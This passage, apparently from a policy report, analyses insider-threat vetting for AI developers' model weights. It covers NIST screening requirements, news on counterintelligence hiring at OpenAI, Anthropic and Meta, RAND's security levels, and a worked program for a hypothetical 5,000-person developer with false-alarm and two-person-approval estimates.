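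That is a common weakness. In *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家*, a 2026 article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, a security recruiter says security teams have no veto and executives do as they like. A former security chief of ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, estimates that 90% of companies ignore the risk that someone will target their executives this way. That is one person's impression, but Nvidia's spending is consistent with it. The company paid nearly $4 million in its 2026 fiscal year for Huang's physical protection, but bodyguards would not prevent a relationship he wanted.

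Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff object, the executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. He suggests teaching executives to recognize manipulation and giving others a way to step in. A company would have to set up that way to step in before it had a particular executive in mind. Limiting a chief executive's access would also protect less than limiting an engineer's, because a chief executive remembers much of what they could give away, including customers, plans, prices, and who is unhappy.

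### What developers say they do

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin, and it has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and has different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

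These statements are too general to compare with 3.9.1e. "Strict" vetting could mean one thorough check at hiring or a new check every year. An outsider also can't tell whether OpenAI introduced its meeting-room rules before or after it found the recorder.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, counted 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and 9 in 2024, according to Ma, who cites Reuters. OpenAI made 22, up from 9, and Nvidia made 16. Most of the jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000. The figures show that the companies are spending more on the problem, but not how many insiders the new staff have found. The counts may also include people who mostly track hackers, because the classification is based on job data.

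According to Huxiu, OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who would look for threats in system logs, access records and interviews, and work with human resources, lawyers and IT. In early 2024, it advertised for a more junior insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. Anthropic has advertised for an internal-risk investigator to handle technical alerts, judge whether outsiders are targeting staff, and conduct "sensitive interviews".

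Such jobs include looking for adverse information, which is the main thing 3.9.2e omits. An investigator who combines logs, office records and interviews could have noticed an engineer's odd questions about executive meetings. In that respect, these companies may already go beyond the NIST text. The requirement would add a commitment to protect systems whenever the investigator finds adverse information, even if a manager would rather wait.

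Some security professionals want much more rescreening. Huxiu reports that the chief security officer of the security equipment maker Verkada recommends background, social and financial checks for companies whose work affects national security, polygraphs where necessary, and regular financial checks after hiring. A California developer could lawfully do parts of this for people with access to trade secrets, but it could not give routine polygraphs.

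#### Access to documents and code

Vetting matters more at a company where each employee can see more of its work. According to the AsiaOne story, five people told Reuters that anyone who could read OpenAI's code could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because the company kept most of its code in one repository. The repository's size once gave some protection because a thief had to find the valuable parts, but AI agents can now search through it.

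OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository doesn't contain model weights. One of the sources said OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, before it found the recorder. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

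### Where does the "below Level 3" report come from?

In early December 2026, news sites reported that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of Level 3 on RAND's five-level scale for protecting model weights. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) credits a Financial Times article. Its named source, Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

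Mehta also writes, without naming the assessors, that security assessments placed both companies "at or below" Level 3, which is looser than Rosen's wording. Neither Rosen's remark nor Mehta's summary identifies which safeguards are missing. Rosen proposes isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers, and restricting employees' access. Only the last concerns staff, so her remark doesn't show whether the companies' vetting is poor.

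Anthropic's August risk report is stronger evidence about insiders. According to Mehta, the company acknowledged in it that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

RAND published the scale in 2024 and defines each level by the attacker that the defenses should stop:

| Level | Attacker | What it implies for staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
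| 1 and 2 | Amateurs, then professional hackers looking for easy targets | Ordinary hiring checks and security training |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | An insider-threat program and a short list of people with access |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | The program has to work against an insider who has professional help |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations | The company has to assume that a service may recruit several people |

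The last column is mostly inferred from the definitions, though RAND's general advice includes running an insider-threat program and reducing the number of people who can reach the weights. An engineer recruited by a major intelligence service is a Level 4 or 5 threat, so a company could reach Level 3 and still be unprepared for the person 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e are meant to address.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments. These would help with 3.9.2e in particular, because a warning that a foreign service had approached someone at the company is adverse information that no employer could collect on its own.

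### A program for a developer of 5,000 people

A hypothetical AI developer in California has 5,000 staff and no government contract. It keeps its model weights on a separate system that 150 people can access, and it adopts both requirements voluntarily.

The developer first has to decide who the 150 are. The list should include anyone who can copy the weights, change who else can copy them, or switch off the logging. It should also include people whose AI agents have those permissions, because an employee can tell an agent to do what the employee's own account can't. A count based only on job titles would probably miss some of these people.

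#### Filling in 3.9.1e

| Blank | The company's choice |
| --- | --- |
| Screening before access | Meet the person and check identity documents, confirm seven years of jobs and any degrees, search criminal records, get a credit report, and collect a signed declaration of outside work and foreign payments, posts and obligations |
| Screening afterwards | Repeat the declaration every year with a half-hour conversation and a search of company registers, and repeat the criminal and credit checks every two years |
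| Reassessment of positions and access | Every three months, and within one working day of a transfer |

The company has split the blank for the kind of screening into two rows so that nobody can read it as a single check at hiring.

The yearly conversation is mainly meant to give honest people a chance to mention a new tie or an approach that made them uncomfortable. The company runs the more expensive record checks less often because they are unlikely to reveal a secret payment. It would also need the notices, consents and individual assessments that California law requires, and a separate policy for its European offices.

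#### Filling in 3.9.2e

The company has to write its own definition of adverse information and should choose its responses in advance. These would apply to all 5,000 staff, although "access" means different things in different jobs.

| What comes to light | Response | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone is copying weights without approval | A security officer closes all of the person's accounts and collects their devices | 15 minutes |
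| Someone hid a payment, a post or an outside company | Pause access to weights on full pay, preserve the logs and ask for an explanation | Same day |
| Someone declares a new foreign tie or an outside job | Keep access, talk it through and record any conditions | 10 working days |
| Someone reports a threat or a suspicious approach | Offer help, don't penalize the person, and consider calling the FBI | Same day |
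| Someone repeatedly searches for executives' meetings or projects unrelated to their work | Have a manager ask why, and pause access if the answer doesn't hold up | 2 working days |
| A repeat check is overdue | Suspend access to weights until it is complete | Automatic |
| Any of these involves an executive or the head of security | A board committee decides, with outside counsel | Same deadlines |

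The list does not include legally protected reports or criticism of the company. The safeguards described earlier for accused staff would apply to every pause.

The deadlines fill a gap in the NIST text. They also cost money, because a 15-minute response requires someone with authority to be on duty at all hours.

#### How many checks and false alarms?

Suppose 30 people join the list each year and 30 leave it. The company would collect 150 declarations from people already on the list, repeat the record checks on 75 of those people, run full checks on the 30 newcomers, and review access 600 times (150 people, four times a year).

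The number of false alarms depends on rates that nobody has measured at an AI company, so the table uses guesses. A company should replace them with its own counts after the first year.

| Source | Assumption about honest staff | False alarms a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 declarations and conversations | 10% need follow-up | 15 |
| 75 repeat record checks | 4% show something that needs an explanation | 3 |
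| 30 checks on newcomers | 10% show something that needs an explanation | 3 |
| Log rules about weights | Each person triggers one every three years | 50 |
| Reports from colleagues | About one for every 75 people | 2 |
| Total | | 73 |

That is between one and two a week, which a small team can handle carefully. At the same rates, a program covering all 5,000 staff would produce about 2,400 a year, and investigators would start clearing them without reading them properly. The company therefore applies the enhanced checks only to the 150.

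Nearly every alarm would still be false. If the list contained one recruited insider, and the program had a 50% chance of flagging that person in a given year, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct. If the list contained an insider in only one year out of ten, about 1 in 1,500 alarms would be correct. The staff who handle the alarms should expect an ordinary explanation and ask for it politely.

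The routine work would take about 850 hours a year, less than half of one person's working time. This assumes an hour for each declaration, two for each repeat record check, six for each newcomer, fifteen minutes for each access review and three hours for each false alarm. If one alarm in ten led to a pause of more than a day, about seven honest people a year would temporarily lose access, which would harm them as well as the company.

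### What smaller access lists and a second approver add

Vetting is meant to lower the chance that any one person with access is working for someone else. A shorter access list reduces the number of people a foreign service could usefully recruit. Two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorization, means that recruiting one of them isn't enough.

Suppose each person on the list independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of agreeing to steal the weights, and vetting stops half of the willing people in time. Both figures are invented, and the second is generous to vetting. The table gives the chance that the company has enough willing people for a theft in a given year.

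| | 150 people with access | 30 people with access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person can copy the weights, no vetting | 14% | 3% |
| One person can copy the weights, with vetting | 7% | 1.5% |
| Copying takes two people, no vetting | 1% | 0.04% |
| Copying takes two people, with vetting | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Cutting the list from 150 to 30 reduces the risk more than vetting does, and requiring a second person reduces it further. Neither measure depends on judging character correctly, and neither falsely flags anyone as a risk. If the chance of recruitment were ten times lower or higher, the percentages would change a lot, but the order of the first three rows would stay the same.

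The figures for two-person approval are too optimistic for at least two reasons. Recruitments may not be independent, since an intelligence service that needs two people can try to recruit two, and people recruit their friends, as Marta Velazquez recruited Ana Montes. Approvers may also be honest but careless. If they approved one improper request in ten, the 1% in the table would rise to about 2.3%. Choosing the approver at random from another team would help with both problems.

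An administrator who can turn off the approval system can act without a second person's approval. The company should require two people to approve changes to that system too, and any emergency override should alert several people as soon as someone uses it.

Shorter lists also slow work. A researcher who loses direct access to weights has to run experiments through a controlled interface or wait for someone else. Rosen acknowledges that stronger security could delay model development. The company could reduce these delays by letting researchers use a model freely while allowing only a few people to move the file that contains it. Researchers usually need the model's outputs, and sometimes its internal activity, but seldom a copy on another machine.

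#### The real cases again

Two-person approval for weights wouldn't have stopped anything that prosecutors allege at OpenAI or proved at Google, because the alleged microphone would have recorded conversations and Ding took documents about chips and software. Both men might also have been outside the 150, and so not covered by the enhanced screening.

The company can extend the idea to documents by letting staff read what their project requires but requiring a colleague's approval to send a large batch outside the company's network. Under a limit of 50 files a month, Ding, who uploaded more than 500 in about a year, could have avoided needing approval by spreading out his uploads. A yearly limit of 100 would have stopped him within the first few months if he worked at a steady pace, but his honest colleagues would also have had to explain their own large transfers.

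For conversations, the company needs locked rooms, regular searches for devices, and fewer people in the meeting.
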